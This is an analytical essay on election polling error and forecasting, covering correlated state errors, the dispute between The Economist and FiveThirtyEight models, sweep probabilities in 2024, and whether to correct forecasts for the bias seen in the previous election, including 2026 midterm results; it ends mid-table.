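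Dropping political weights would also have been risky. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys in 2026. Without a correction, polls would have contained too many Democrats. Because polls understated Democratic support that year, this might have brought some of them closer to the result by accident, but the same samples would have been badly wrong in an election with even turnout between the parties.

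The ranking of individual pollsters is weak evidence at best. Times/Siena, which was not weighting on recalled vote as of early 2025, came third for accuracy among final national House polls in a list that Rothschild cites. AtlasIntel compiled that list, ranked itself first, and measured accuracy against its own projection of the result. Its chief executive credits the firm's success in 2024 to careful turnout modeling, which is consistent with the idea that turnout assumptions matter more than whether a pollster uses past vote.

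The claim that fixes for Trump-era errors caused the 2026 miss is therefore partly right. Weighting to the 2024 electorate would have produced an error of the observed size and direction wherever pollsters applied it to likely voters, and denial of past Trump votes probably added a point or so. How many pollsters weighted likely voters this way is unknown. Sorting the final polls by whether the firm matched adults or likely voters to the 2024 electorate would provide the count, and comparing the two groups' errors would test the claim.

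## How forecast models represent errors shared across states

Forecasters have to allow for a shared polling error before they know its size or direction, whatever its cause. This matters most in presidential elections because almost every state gives all its electoral votes to its statewide winner. The national outcome depends on which combination of states each candidate wins, and forecasters can't calculate the chance of a combination without deciding how closely the errors in different states are related.

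### National, group and local error

The error in a state's polling average can be treated as the sum of three parts:

error in state *s* = *N* + *G*ₛ + *U*ₛ

*N* is the national part, which is the same everywhere. *G*ₛ is the part a state shares with similar states. *U*ₛ belongs to that state alone and includes any chance error left after averaging its polls. Suppose each part averages zero and is independent of the other two, with standard deviations of σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ points of margin. If *r* is the correlation between the group parts of two states, then

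variance in one state = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

covariance between two states = σ₁² + *r*σ₂²

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two states' errors. The local part of the error adds to each state's variance but not to the covariance, so a larger local part lowers the correlation.

Suppose polls overstate the Democratic margin by 6 points among voters without a degree and are accurate among graduates. If half the country's voters have no degree, the national error is 3 points. The error is 3.6 points in a state where 60% of voters have no degree, and 2.4 points in a state where 40% have none. The group part is the difference from the national error, so it is +0.6 points in the first state and −0.6 in the second. The signs are opposite even though polls overstate the Democratic margin in both states.

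### Seven tied states

Suppose the polls show a tie in each of seven states, and the polling error in each state is the sum of an error shared by all seven and an independent error specific to that state, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total error in a state then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and the correlation between the errors in any two states is 9/18, or 0.5.

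Republicans win a state when its polls were too favourable to Democrats, which happens when *N* + *U*ₛ is above zero, so *N* is greater than −*U*ₛ. They win all seven states when *N* is greater than all seven values of −*U*ₛ. These seven values and *N* are eight independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability of a Republican sweep is therefore 1/8, as is that of a Democratic sweep. If the states' errors were independent, each party's probability of a sweep would be (1/2)⁷, or 1/128.

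The same argument gives the probability of every other result. *N* is equally likely to take any rank among the eight draws, so the Republicans are equally likely to win any number of the states, from none to all seven. The states would split four to three 25% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 55% if the errors were independent.

| Correlation between states | Chance that one named party wins all seven | Standard deviation of the average error |
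|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.2 |

*Seven tied states. The error in each state has a standard deviation of 4.2 points in every row.*

Each state, taken alone, is the same in every row, with an even chance for each party and errors of the same size. The rows differ only in how the states' errors are related.

### From Linzer's model to The Economist's

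Most forecasters calculate these probabilities by simulation. A computer draws a set of errors for all the states, adds them to the polling averages, counts each candidate's electoral votes, and repeats the process thousands of times. A candidate's chance of winning is the share of simulated elections they win. *Digging into election models* (2020), an explanation of the method, notes that ordinary sampling error is probably negligible in the most heavily polled states. The forecast there depends mainly on the modeler's assumptions about other kinds of error.

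Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, introduced a model that many later forecasters adapted. It treats the Democratic share of the two-party vote in state *i* on day *j*, π, as

logit(π) = β + δ

where β follows opinion in that state and δ is a national effect, the same for every state on a given day. Both drift from day to day in normally distributed steps. This helps with states that have few polls, because movement elsewhere suggests what has probably happened there. Each state also starts with its own forecast, based on factors such as economic growth and the president's approval rating, and the polls gradually replace it as the election approaches.

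The model shares information about campaign trends but has no term for an error that all the polls share. It treats each poll as a random sample of voters and sets δ to zero on election day, so the final forecast for each state depends on that state's own β. Linzer knew that pollsters' methods made the results vary more than random samples would, but he judged the resulting overconfidence to be minimal. Differences between firms usually cancel out in an average, as he noted, but an error that every firm makes does not.

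The test on 2008 could not expose this weakness because state polls that year had almost no overall lean. On election day, the model picked the wrong winner only in Indiana and missed state vote shares by an average of 1.4 points. Its 95% interval for Barack Obama's electoral votes was 338 to 387, and he won 365. Even with so little lean in the polls, fewer than 80% of state results fell within the model's 90% intervals at the end of the campaign. Linzer attributed this mainly to states with few polls.

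Pierre Kremp (pakremp, 2016) adapted the model for the next open presidential race. He added national polls, differences between polling firms and, most importantly, polling errors correlated across states. *State and national presidential election forecasting model* (Gelman and Heidemanns, 2020) describes the code for The Economist's 2020 forecast as an improvement on Kremp's version.

The Economist's forecast keeps Linzer's basic structure and adds several kinds of error. In the Harvard Data Science Review version of the paper by Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), the expected result θ of a state poll is

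logit(θ) = μ + α + ζ + ξ

Here μ is the state's true opinion on the day of the poll, and α covers known features of the poll, such as the firm, whether it interviewed by telephone or online, and whether it adjusted for party. ζ is an error specific to that poll, while ξ is an error common to all polls of the state. The model draws ξ for all states together from a multivariate normal distribution, so the states' errors can be correlated. More polls help average out ζ but not ξ.

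Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) describe the earlier version in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*. They measured similarity between states by calculating correlations from past election results and characteristics such as education. They set any negative correlations to zero, then added a constant to every entry in the correlation matrix so that even dissimilar states would tend to move together. The model uses the same matrix, scaled differently, for changes in opinion and for polling errors.

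Gelman's *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020) describes an experiment in which the team moved every Pennsylvania poll 4 points towards Joe Biden and ran the model again. Biden's estimated share in the state rose by only about 3 points, because the model allows for all the polls in a state being wrong together.

The same post gives enough information to estimate the correlation between states. The forecast of the national vote had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points of vote share. The difference between a state and the nation had a standard deviation of 1.2 points in heavily polled states and up to 2.1 in others. If those differences were independent across states, the correlation would be 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.2²), or 0.61, between two heavily polled states and 0.34 between two of the least certain ones. Similar states would have higher correlations, because the model also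 links their differences from the nation.

### FiveThirtyEight and Silver Bulletin

FiveThirtyEight's model starts more directly from the polls in each state. Nate Silver kept the rights to the model when he left the site in 2023. *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (Silver, 2024) describes the Silver Bulletin version as nearly identical to FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model. FiveThirtyEight, by then called 538, published a separate forecast in 2024 under Morris.

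Silver estimates the correlation between states from data on religion, demographics, geography and politics. For 2024 he divided the religious groups more finely, for example by separating Black evangelicals from members of mostly white evangelical churches. His model also adjusts its overall uncertainty with an index of nine components. One of them slightly lowers the uncertainty when a candidate from the previous election runs again, because voters know that candidate well.

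| Model | How it measures similarity between states | Where the size of shared error comes from | Shape of the error distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzer, 2013 | One national trend for all states | No term for shared polling error | Normal |
| The Economist, 2020 | Past results and characteristics such as education, with no negative correlations | Past polls, checked against the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections | Normal |
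| FiveThirtyEight, 2020, and Silver Bulletin, 2024 | Religious, demographic, geographic and political data | Past elections, adjusted by an index of uncertainty | Wider tails |

### Estimating shared error from a few elections

Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and modern polling covers only a handful of elections, too few to estimate how each pair's errors are related. Modelers therefore infer the correlations from the states' characteristics. Even the overall size of the shared error, which is a single number, is hard to estimate.

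If errors are normally distributed and have no lasting direction, the average signed errors in state polls for the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024 give a rough estimate of 2.4 points for the standard deviation of the national part. With only seven elections, the 95% range for that standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 5 points. In the example of seven tied states with separate errors of 3 points, a given party's chance of winning all seven is 5% at the low end of that range and 22% at the high end.

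Modelers therefore have to use judgment. Heidemanns and colleagues started with a polling error of 3 points, based on past polls, and then checked whether the forecasts looked reasonable. They acknowledge that the results depend on such choices. According to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the model's 95% intervals even in 2008, 2012 and 2016, the elections used to check it, when only 5% should have. A couple were three or four standard deviations from the forecast.

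One remedy is a t-distribution, which resembles the normal curve but gives very large errors a higher probability. Scarce data are a good reason to use one. If a forecaster estimates the standard deviation of a normally distributed error from seven past elections, the next error divided by that estimate follows a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The probability of a miss of more than three estimated standard deviations in a given direction is then 1%, compared with 0.13% if the forecaster treated the estimate as exact.

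When Biden had about an 85% chance of winning, The Economist's team tested a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom but kept the normal distribution because it was simpler and gave almost the same results. By late October the model gave him a 95% chance of winning the Electoral College and more than a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, and the tails of the distribution had become important. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman gave the example of a candidate leading by three standard deviations, who has a 99.9% chance of winning under a normal distribution and a 98% chance under the t-distribution. He thought in retrospect that the team should have used the t-distribution.

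If a modeler puts heavy tails in the national part of the error, the model gives a higher chance that polls will be badly wrong everywhere at once. Heavy tails in the local parts instead produce isolated upsets, so a surprising result in one state gives little information about the others.

### The 2016 forecasts

On election day in 2016, forecasters using much the same polls gave Hillary Clinton very different chances of winning. *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016), in Quanta Magazine, reported her chances as over 99% in the forecast from the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, and in the low 70s in FiveThirtyEight's. *Unskewing the Election* (2016), also written that day, noted that FiveThirtyEight's forecast showed a much closer race than most others.

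A simple calculation shows how much of this gap could come from assumptions about correlation. In a hypothetical country of equally sized states, Clinton has a 71% chance of winning each state and needs a majority of them to win the election. The table gives her chance of winning the election.

| Correlation between states | Seven states | Fifteen states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 77% |
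| 1 | 71% | 71% |

If the error is entirely shared, Clinton wins every state or none, so her overall chance is the same as her chance in one state. If the errors are independent, an unlucky loss in one state doesn't change her chances in the others, and she will probably make up for it by winning elsewhere. Changing the correlation from zero to one therefore lowers her overall chance by 18 points with seven states and by 25 with fifteen. The two real forecasts differed by about 28 points, so correlation could account for roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gap.

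This is only an illustration, because the real states differed in size and closeness, and the forecasters may also have disagreed about how large the errors could be. It does suggest that a forecaster doesn't need to know the correlation precisely, but that assuming almost none is a serious mistake. With fifteen states, raising the correlation from zero to 0.5 lowers Clinton's chance by 19 points, while raising it from 0.5 to one lowers it by only 6 more.

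The errors that year were not independent, since FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts understated Trump's support in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Tierney and Volfovsky attribute much of the overconfidence in election forecasts to the assumption that polls are independent random samples. Modeling correlated errors doesn't correct bias in the polls themselves. When Heidemanns and colleagues ran their 2020 model on the 2016 polls, it still overrated Clinton in key Midwestern states, though its extra error terms made it less certain than a simple polling average.

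*Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Irizarry, 2016) compared the results in the most competitive states with FiveThirtyEight's ranges and concluded that, statistically, Silver had been right. Trump's victory does favor FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Princeton's, because it was about 29 times as likely under a 29% chance as under Princeton's 1%. But it can't show that giving Clinton a 71% chance was better than giving her, say, 60% or 80%. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue more generally that there are not yet enough data to support forecasters' claims that they predict elections well.

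### The dispute over state correlations in 2020

Four years later, Gelman thought FiveThirtyEight's correlations between states were too low. In *problem of between state correlations* (2020), he argued that low correlations would force a modeler to exaggerate the uncertainty in each state. Suppose there are 50 states of equal size and the forecaster wants the national error to have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the correlation between states is 0.5, each state needs a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If it is 0.1, each state needs 8.7 points, because most of the separate errors cancel out in the national average. Some of the resulting state forecasts will look absurd. FiveThirtyEight's published scenarios included one in which Biden won every state except New Jersey, which is usually safely Democratic.

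Gelman then found a file of 40,000 simulated elections on FiveThirtyEight's website and calculated the correlations directly. Gelman (2020), in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, reported these results:

| If Trump wins | Chance that he also wins | If he loses the first state | If he wins the first state | Correlation between the two states |
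|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 6% | 61% | 0.81 |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 13% | 39% | 0.43 |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 80% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Washington | Mississippi | 90% | 31% | −0.42 |

The first row makes sense, since Wisconsin and Pennsylvania are similar and often move together, but the last two rows do not. A Trump victory in New Jersey would almost certainly mean that polls had badly understated his support or that opinion had swung his way, and either should have made Alaska safer for him. Random variation in the simulations can't explain the drop, because Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of them, or roughly 400, which is enough to estimate his chance in Alaska to within about 5 points.

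The second row suggests a problem in the tails. A correlation of 0.43 means that a 10-point improvement for Trump in New Jersey should go with a rise of about 4.3 points in Pennsylvania. That would lift his expected share in Pennsylvania from 47% to about 51% and make him the favorite, but he won the state in only 39% of those simulations. The two states moved together near the middle of the distribution but not at the extremes. Gelman had already suspected that FiveThirtyEight was adding independent errors with wide tails to each state, which would have this effect.

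That would not explain the negative correlations. Gelman guessed that FiveThirtyEight had calculated how similar the states were without considering what makes a forecast wrong. The example of voters without a degree shows how negative correlations could result. If one state has an above-average share of these voters and another has a below-average share, their group errors have opposite signs, even when polls lean the same way in both. A model that gives too much weight to the group part of the error and too little to the national part will predict that such states move in opposite directions.

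Under the covariance formula, a correlation of −0.42 between Washington and Mississippi means the national part could have been at most 29% of the variance, even if the two states had perfectly opposite group errors and no local error. Polling errors since 2016 have been far more alike across the country than so small a national part would suggest.

Silver replied that the correlations were "based on microdata" and that The Economist's team had misunderstood the model because they had not read its methodology. He thought extreme cases were worth examining but called Gelman's examples "more debatable than wrong". He had also defended making conservative choices about the tails. A reader who commented on Gelman's post defended the model more specifically, arguing that a Trump win in New Jersey might be too large an upset for any plausible national swing to produce, so its most likely cause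 would be something peculiar to the state.

The reader's argument could explain why New Jersey's result would be of little use in predicting Alaska's, but not why a Trump win in New Jersey should make his chances in Alaska much worse. Gelman had the better case on these correlations, but they mattered less for the overall forecast because they involved states that were unlikely to decide the election. FlowingData's *comparing correlation in the fivethirtyeight and economist election forecasts* (2020) summarises an analysis by Adam Pearce, who found that the two models mostly agreed outside two clusters of states. One remaining difference was Hawaii, whose correlation with Washington and Oregon was about 0.7 in FiveThirtyEight's model and 0.2 in The Economist's.

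The Economist's model had the opposite weakness, with ranges almost as narrow in rarely polled states as in swing states, because it relied heavily on national polls and on how each state had voted relative to the country in the past. It gave Biden less than a 1% chance of winning South Dakota, where it had a single poll, while FiveThirtyEight gave him 6%. Gelman thought FiveThirtyEight's ranges were too wide in such states but acknowledged that his own team's might be too narrow.

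The result gave some support to Silver's caution. The day after the election, in *post election post* (2020), Gelman expected Biden's share of the two-party vote to be near the bottom of The Economist's final 95% range of 51.6% to 57.1%. Biden's 306 electoral votes were well within the forecast range of 259 to 515. In *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), Gelman conceded that his team's treatment of correlations between states had caused "weird things" in its estimates of uncertainty. He described FiveThirtyEight's approach as more directly empirical, and said it had its own problems but was not biased towards overconfidence.

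### The chance of a sweep in 2024

The 2024 polls were so close that either candidate could win all seven swing states if the polls shared a modest error. *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election* (Morris, 2024) gave Kamala Harris a 50% chance of winning and Donald Trump 49%. Trump led by 2.1 points in Arizona, 0.9 in North Carolina, 0.8 in Georgia and 0.3 in Nevada. Harris led by 1.0 in Wisconsin and Michigan and 0.2 in Pennsylvania. The average polling error predicted by the model was 3.8 points, and a uniform shift of 4 points would give Trump 312 electoral votes or Harris 319.

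The day before the election, Silver's model gave Trump a 21.4% chance of sweeping the seven swing states and Harris a 12.6% chance, according to WTAM's *Donald Trump's Chances of Winning a Landslide, According to Nate Silver* (2024). A forum post titled *Nate Silver* quotes his account of the final simulations, in which the chances were 20% and 14%. Silver Bulletin later confirmed that a Trump sweep and a Harris sweep were the two most likely outcomes in those states.

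The table compares the final figures with what 538's polling averages imply under different assumptions. The calculations assume an average miss of 3.8 points in each state and normally distributed errors.

| Assumption about errors | Trump wins all seven | Harris wins all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between states | 1% | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 10% |
| Entirely shared | 42% | 33% |
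| Silver Bulletin's final forecast | 20% | 14% |

If the states' errors had been independent, the chance that one candidate or the other would sweep the states would have been about 1.5%. In Silver's forecast it was 34%. If his model expected errors of a similar size, that corresponds to a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 among the states' errors.

Trump won all seven swing states in 2024. 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) reports that this was the single most likely outcome in 538's final forecast. If polling errors were independent across states, a sweep would have had a probability of about 1%, so the result is strong evidence against independence. It doesn't establish how high the correlation should be, because a model with entirely shared errors would have made a sweep even more likely.

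A forecaster who expects strongly correlated errors should also expect some sweeps to extend beyond the swing states. When Trump won all seven swing states in simulations from Silver's model, he also won New Mexico 22% of the time, Minnesota 21% and Virginia 10%. In the actual election, he lost all three. The exact set of states he won was still the most common map in the simulations, although it appeared in only 6% of them.

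Correlation between state errors by itself makes a sweep more likely for both candidates. Trump's higher chance of a sweep in Silver's forecast came from his small leads in five of the seven states, not from an expectation that polls would understate him again. 538 likewise assumed the error was equally likely to favor either party, although polls had understated Trump in both of his previous elections.

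## Whether to adjust a forecast for the last election's bias

After polls have leaned towards one party, a forecaster can still centre the next forecast on the polling average and allow for error in either direction, as 538 did in 2024. The forecaster can instead move the centre by the bias they expect.

In a close race, adjusting for the last election's bias can make a large difference. Suppose the polls show a tie and the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A forecast centred on the polls gives each candidate a 50% chance. If the forecaster expects the polls to be 3 points too favourable to the Democrat, the forecast is centred on a 3-point Republican lead and gives the Republican a 76% chance. A forecaster who thinks the bias is as likely to vanish as to return can average the two forecasts, which gives the Republican a 63% chance. The average forecast is centred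 on a 1.5-point Republican lead, and its standard deviation is larger, about 4.5 points, because the size of the bias is uncertain.

How much to subtract depends on how strongly errors repeat. Suppose they average zero over many elections, with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of φ between one election and the next. If a forecaster subtracts a fraction *k* of the last error, the variance of the remaining error is

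σ²(1 − 2*k*φ + *k*²)

Subtracting all of the last error (*k* = 1) reduces the variance only if φ is above 0.5. The best fraction to subtract is φ. When φ is 0.5, subtracting half of the last error makes the typical miss 13% smaller, while subtracting all of it leaves the typical miss unchanged.

### Forecasters and pollsters on both sides

Nate Silver objects that the record is too short to justify adjusting. Ornedo (2026), in *Nate Silver Calls Out ‘Boring’ Pundits Missing the Biggest Midterm Clues*, quotes posts from two weeks before the midterms in which Silver complained that analysts who expect the last election to repeat itself are "overfitting from n=1 or n=2 samples". Overfitting means matching a model so closely to past data that it reproduces accidents as if they were lasting patterns. Silver acknowledged that old data can become obsolete, but added that after the pattern changes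 once, it is hard to know when it will change again.

The case for adjusting is that polls miss particular kinds of people, and those people don't change much in two or four years. Nate Cohn told Silver Bulletin in early 2025 that surveys had always struggled to reach less educated people and irregular voters. Even in the 2000s, before response rates collapsed, unweighted samples contained far too many graduates. Trump did unusually well among the people polls miss, and Cohn did not expect Democrats to suddenly return to parity among them.

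The Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini also doubted that the problem was unique to Trump, because polls had often understated Republican candidates for the Senate. By October 2026 he had a figure for Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, where polls at the same stage of the campaigns from 2018 to 2024 had, according to Ornedo, overstated Democratic Senate candidates by 6.2 points. Chaz Nuttycombe of State Navigate said that rural Republicans in one Iowa legislative district had not answered the group's survey, which he suggested might be a warning about Iowa polls in general.

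Ruffini's figure covers two midterms as well as two Trump elections, so it suggests a regional bias that might persist without Trump. But it comes from only a few races in three states. Ruffini said in 2025 that the 2026 Senate races would help settle the question, and in those races polls understated Democrats by 3.3 points on average. If the error in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio matched that average, a forecast that subtracted 6.2 points there would have been 9.5 points too favourable to Republicans.

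Natalie Jackson of GQR leaned towards the view that the polling error was specific to Trump, but thought that whether it continued would depend on the next nominee. JD Vance might inherit Trump's following, while a nominee like Nikki Haley might bring back conditions closer to those of 2012. On this view, a forecaster who wants to adjust in 2028 has to predict which voters the nominee will attract before estimating how badly polls will miss them.

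Pollsters' corrections make the next error even harder to predict. Suppose raw samples lean 5 points towards Democrats in two successive elections. In the first, pollsters' weights remove 1 point of the lean, so the published polls are off by 4. Pollsters then improve their weights, which remove 4 points in the second election and leave an error of 1. A forecaster who subtracts the earlier 4-point error turns that 1-point lean towards Democrats into a 3-point lean towards Republicans.

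Errors can also change when methods stay much the same. Cohn expected few pollsters to make major changes between 2024 and 2026, because they had spent eight years experimenting and were fairly satisfied with the results. The average error nevertheless moved 6.2 points, from +2.7 to −3.5. Scott Clement, the Washington Post's polling director, wrote before the midterms that nobody can know in advance which party the polls will overestimate.

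Morris (2020), in *How not to “unskew” the polls*, took a position between the two sides. "Unskewing" means adjusting polls that an analyst believes contain too many of one party's supporters. Morris considered the theory sound because polls can have such a skew, but warned that adjusting them to match a fixed partisan benchmark usually fails.

### Showing the scenarios without choosing one

A forecaster can also leave the main forecast unadjusted and show how each possible bias would change the result. In the last week of October 2026, *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) introduced a tool on the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne that applied each state's past polling misses to its current polling average. Users could choose the misses of 2018 and 2022 or those of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Democrats would have 54 Senate seats if the polls were exactly right, but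 they led by less than 3 points in Alaska, Maine, Kansas and Iowa.

Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) reports that on election day Morris put the Democrats at 54 seats if polls missed as they had in the two earlier midterms, and at 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. Fifty would have left Republicans in control, because the vice president breaks ties. In *The 3-Point Problem in Nate Silver's 16 October Senate Midterms Forecast*, Whaley (2026) also got 50 Democratic seats by moving the polls 3 points towards Republicans.

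These scenarios show that control of the Senate depended on which precedent applied. They were less useful for judging what could happen, because the recent midterms offered no example of a large miss in the Democrats' favour. *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout* (Morris, 2026) had covered that possibility in mid-October by using the size of past errors but not their direction. It compared polling averages 18 days before each election since 2000 with the results in competitive Senate races. A typical national miss of 3.7 points, with some extra noise in each state, gave the Democrats from 47 to 56 seats. The upper end included South Carolina, where the Republican did lose.

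### Simple rules tested on past elections

The errors since 2016 allow a rough test of two rules for adjusting a forecast. One is to subtract the previous election's average error, whatever kind of election it was. The other is to subtract the error from Trump's last election when he is running again, and to make no adjustment in midterms.

| Election | Error with no adjustment | Error after subtracting the previous election's | Error after adjusting only in Trump years |
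|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +0.1 |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 | −0.6 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| 2026 | −3.5 | −6.2 | −3.5 |
| Average miss, ignoring direction | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

*Points of margin over all offices. The unadjusted errors for 2018 to 2024 come from Pasek and colleagues and the one for 2026 from Morris.*

Subtracting the previous election's error nearly doubles the average miss, and reduces the miss only in 2020, by a tenth of a point. The adjustment does badly because elections with Trump on the ballot have alternated with midterms, so it always applies the error from one kind of election to the other. The 2026 figure comes from a different dataset, but the conclusion holds without it, as the average miss is then 4.0 points with the adjustment and 2.0 without.

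The Trump-year rule looks much better, cutting the average miss for 2020 and 2024 from about 3.7 points to 1.7, but those are only two cases. In 2020 a forecaster would have had to trust the rule based on one earlier election. Some of its success also comes from hindsight, since a forecaster who knew only about 2016 had no firm reason to leave the 2018 polls unadjusted. A rule that adjusted in every presidential year would have made the same corrections, so the Trump-year rule's success is no evidence that Trump himself causes the polling error.

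From 2004 to 2024, state presidential polls missed by an average of 2.2 points in either direction, and subtracting the previous presidential election's error would have left that average unchanged. The adjustment would have raised the average miss from 1.6 points to 2.8 over the first four elections, then lowered it from 3.3 to about 1 over the last two. For national polls, it would have raised the average miss over the whole period from 2.0 points to 2.8.

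For state polls, adjusting for the previous election's bias would have done the most harm in 2016. State polls had understated Barack Obama by 1.9 points in 2012, so a forecaster who corrected for that would have moved the 2016 averages towards Hillary Clinton and increased the error from 3.3 points to 5.2. The repeated errors that now make adjustment attractive began with the 2016 election.

### The 2016 errors applied to 2020 polls

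Shortly before the 2020 election, the Harvard researchers Isakov and Kuriwaki tried a more careful version of the Trump-year rule in *Towards Principled Unskewing*. They studied polls in 12 battleground states using Meng's measure of how strongly being in a sample is related to supporting a candidate. They asked what the 2020 polls would imply if nonresponse among Trump's supporters was as large as in 2016 and pollsters had become no better at correcting for it through weighting.

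They presented these assumptions as hypothetical. The weighting assumption was already doubtful, because many more state pollsters had begun to weight by education. The researchers called their work a "cautionary tale", The Harvard Crimson (2020) reported. Kuriwaki also thought forecasters should emphasise expected vote shares over chances of winning, since some people mistook a 93% chance of a Clinton win for 93% of the vote.

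The correction was in the right direction, and a cruder calculation suggests that its central assumption was roughly correct. The average error across all state presidential polls was +3.3 points in 2016 and +4.0 in 2020, so subtracting the 2016 error from the 2020 polls would have left an average error of less than a point. This shows that the general warning was sound, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the 12 individual estimates, which could have been too high in some states and too low in others.

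### A correction carried from 2020 to 2024

A survey organisation can go further than a forecaster because it has each respondent's answers. Metrick and Wang used the Cooperative Election Study, the same survey that Chooi corrected with 2016 data. They kept validated voters who reported backing a major-party presidential candidate, 26,951 people in 2020 and 22,061 in 2024. The median number of respondents per district was 62 in 2020 and 50 in 2024, across 436 districts including Washington, D.C.

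They began with MRP, using age, gender, race, education, region and the previous presidential result to estimate the vote of 120 demographic groups in each district. In both elections, the resulting district estimates of the Republican share were 16 to 18 points too low on average.

The estimates were also too close together. MRP pulls the estimate for a small sample towards what the model predicts for similar places, which makes districts look more alike than they are. In 2024, every additional 10 points of actual Republican support added about 3.5 points to the shortfall.

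Metrick and Wang corrected both faults with one formula:

logit(θ′) = (logit(θ) − *b*)/(1 − λ)

θ is the uncorrected Republican share and θ′ the corrected one. Subtracting *b* shifts every district, and dividing by 1 − λ spreads the districts further apart. The formula works on log-odds because unequal response rates, which multiply the odds of support, add a constant to their logarithm. On the percentage scale, the same difference in response rates produces a larger error in a close district than in a lopsided one.

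They chose the two parameters so that the remaining 2020 errors had no straight-line or curved relationship with the actual results. This gave *b* = −0.752 and λ = 0.275. With these values, an uncorrected estimate of 30% becomes 47%, and one of 40% becomes 62%. They then applied the same values to 2024.

| Estimate of the 2024 Republican share | Districts inside the 95% range | Results above the range | Results below the range | Root mean square error |
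|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, unadjusted | 63.1% | 160 | 1 | 13.4 |
| MRP, corrected on the percentage scale | 91.5% | 37 | 0 | 5.8 |
| MRP, corrected on the log-odds scale | 98.2% | 7 | 1 | 4.1 |

*Errors are in points of the two-party vote share. Figures from Metrick and Wang.*

The log-odds correction put 428 of the 436 results inside their ranges. But the corrected estimates were on average 1.6 points too low for Republicans, after being almost exactly right in 2020. Metrick and Wang describe this change of about 1.7 points as a shift specific to 2024. An error of 1.6 points in one party's share is 3.2 points in the margin, slightly more than the average error of that year's published polls. The correction removed most of a large skew, but the remaining error was enough to put the wrong candidate ahead in a close national race.

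The district ranges were so wide that they could contain a high share of results despite such an error. In New York's 3rd district, for example, the range ran from 30% to 51%. A shift of 1.6 points seldom pushes a result outside a range that wide, but when it affects nearly every district, it does not average out in the national total.

Some of the failures were in districts where the electorate was changing fastest. In the seven districts where the result was above the range, the median swing towards Republicans since 2020 was 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 in districts where the result was inside it. In New York's 6th, the corrected estimate was 33.7% and the result was 46.7%. Metrick and Wang suggest that a survey panel is least likely to have recruited the newest members of a party's coalition. If so, a correction based on the last election will work worst when a party is gaining new kinds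 of voters.

More detailed corrections did no better. The researchers tried applying the shift within each demographic group, then also letting it vary with the Black share of a district's population. The second version raised the typical 2024 error from 4.1 points to 4.6, and all 11 of its misses were in districts where it had overestimated Republicans. Patterns by race had not carried over between the elections. In 2020, the simpler correction had overestimated Republicans in heavily Hispanic districts, but that relationship was less than a quarter as strong in 2024.

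The test was also easier than a real forecast. Metrick and Wang used the votes people reported after the election and official records of who voted, whereas a forecaster would have only stated intentions and a likely-voter model. They also used population data published after the 2024 election.

### The opposite skew in 1988

Metrick and Wang also measured the survey's partisan skew directly, by comparing the number of respondents from each party with the 2020 result. Republican voters entered the sample at about 0.6 times the odds of Democratic voters, so in an evenly divided district, 37.5% of respondents would be Republicans. The survey's weights counted each Republican about 1.4 times as much as each Democrat, which raised that share only to about 45%. These figures reflect willingness to answer and every other step that brought people into the analysis, including joining the panel and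 being matched to a voting record.

The same kind of model had shown the opposite skew in Little and Gelman's study of the 1988 CBS polls, where George H. W. Bush's supporters entered the sample at about 1.15 times the odds of his opponent's. Correcting the 2020 survey with the 1988 ratio would have lowered the Republican share in the evenly divided district from 37.5% to about 34%, further from the true 50%.

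The comparison mixes a change over time with a change of method, from telephone calls to an online panel. It shows that the skew has no permanent direction, but not when or why it reversed. Metrick and Wang propose estimating the skew for every presidential election since 2008, which would show when it changed and how quickly a correction goes out of date.

Trump was on the ballot in both 2020 and 2024, so their test does not show whether the correction would work without him. Chooi's correction, from 2016 to 2024, has the same limitation. Together the two studies suggest that the skew in this survey was fairly stable across Trump's three elections.

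Simply subtracting the last error fails despite that stability. Metrick and Wang corrected estimates that still had a large skew, using a survey that recruited people in much the same way each time. A forecaster sees only published margins, which contain whatever error is left after dozens of firms have weighted their samples and chosen their likely voters. Pollsters can learn from the past skew of their own samples, but the leftover error is much less likely to repeat.

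### What the 2026 forecasts said

By election day in 2026, every major forecaster expected the Democrats to win the House, and most favoured them in the Senate. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, collected the forecasters' final win probabilities.

| Forecaster or market | Chance of a Democratic House | Chance of a Democratic Senate |
|---|---|---|
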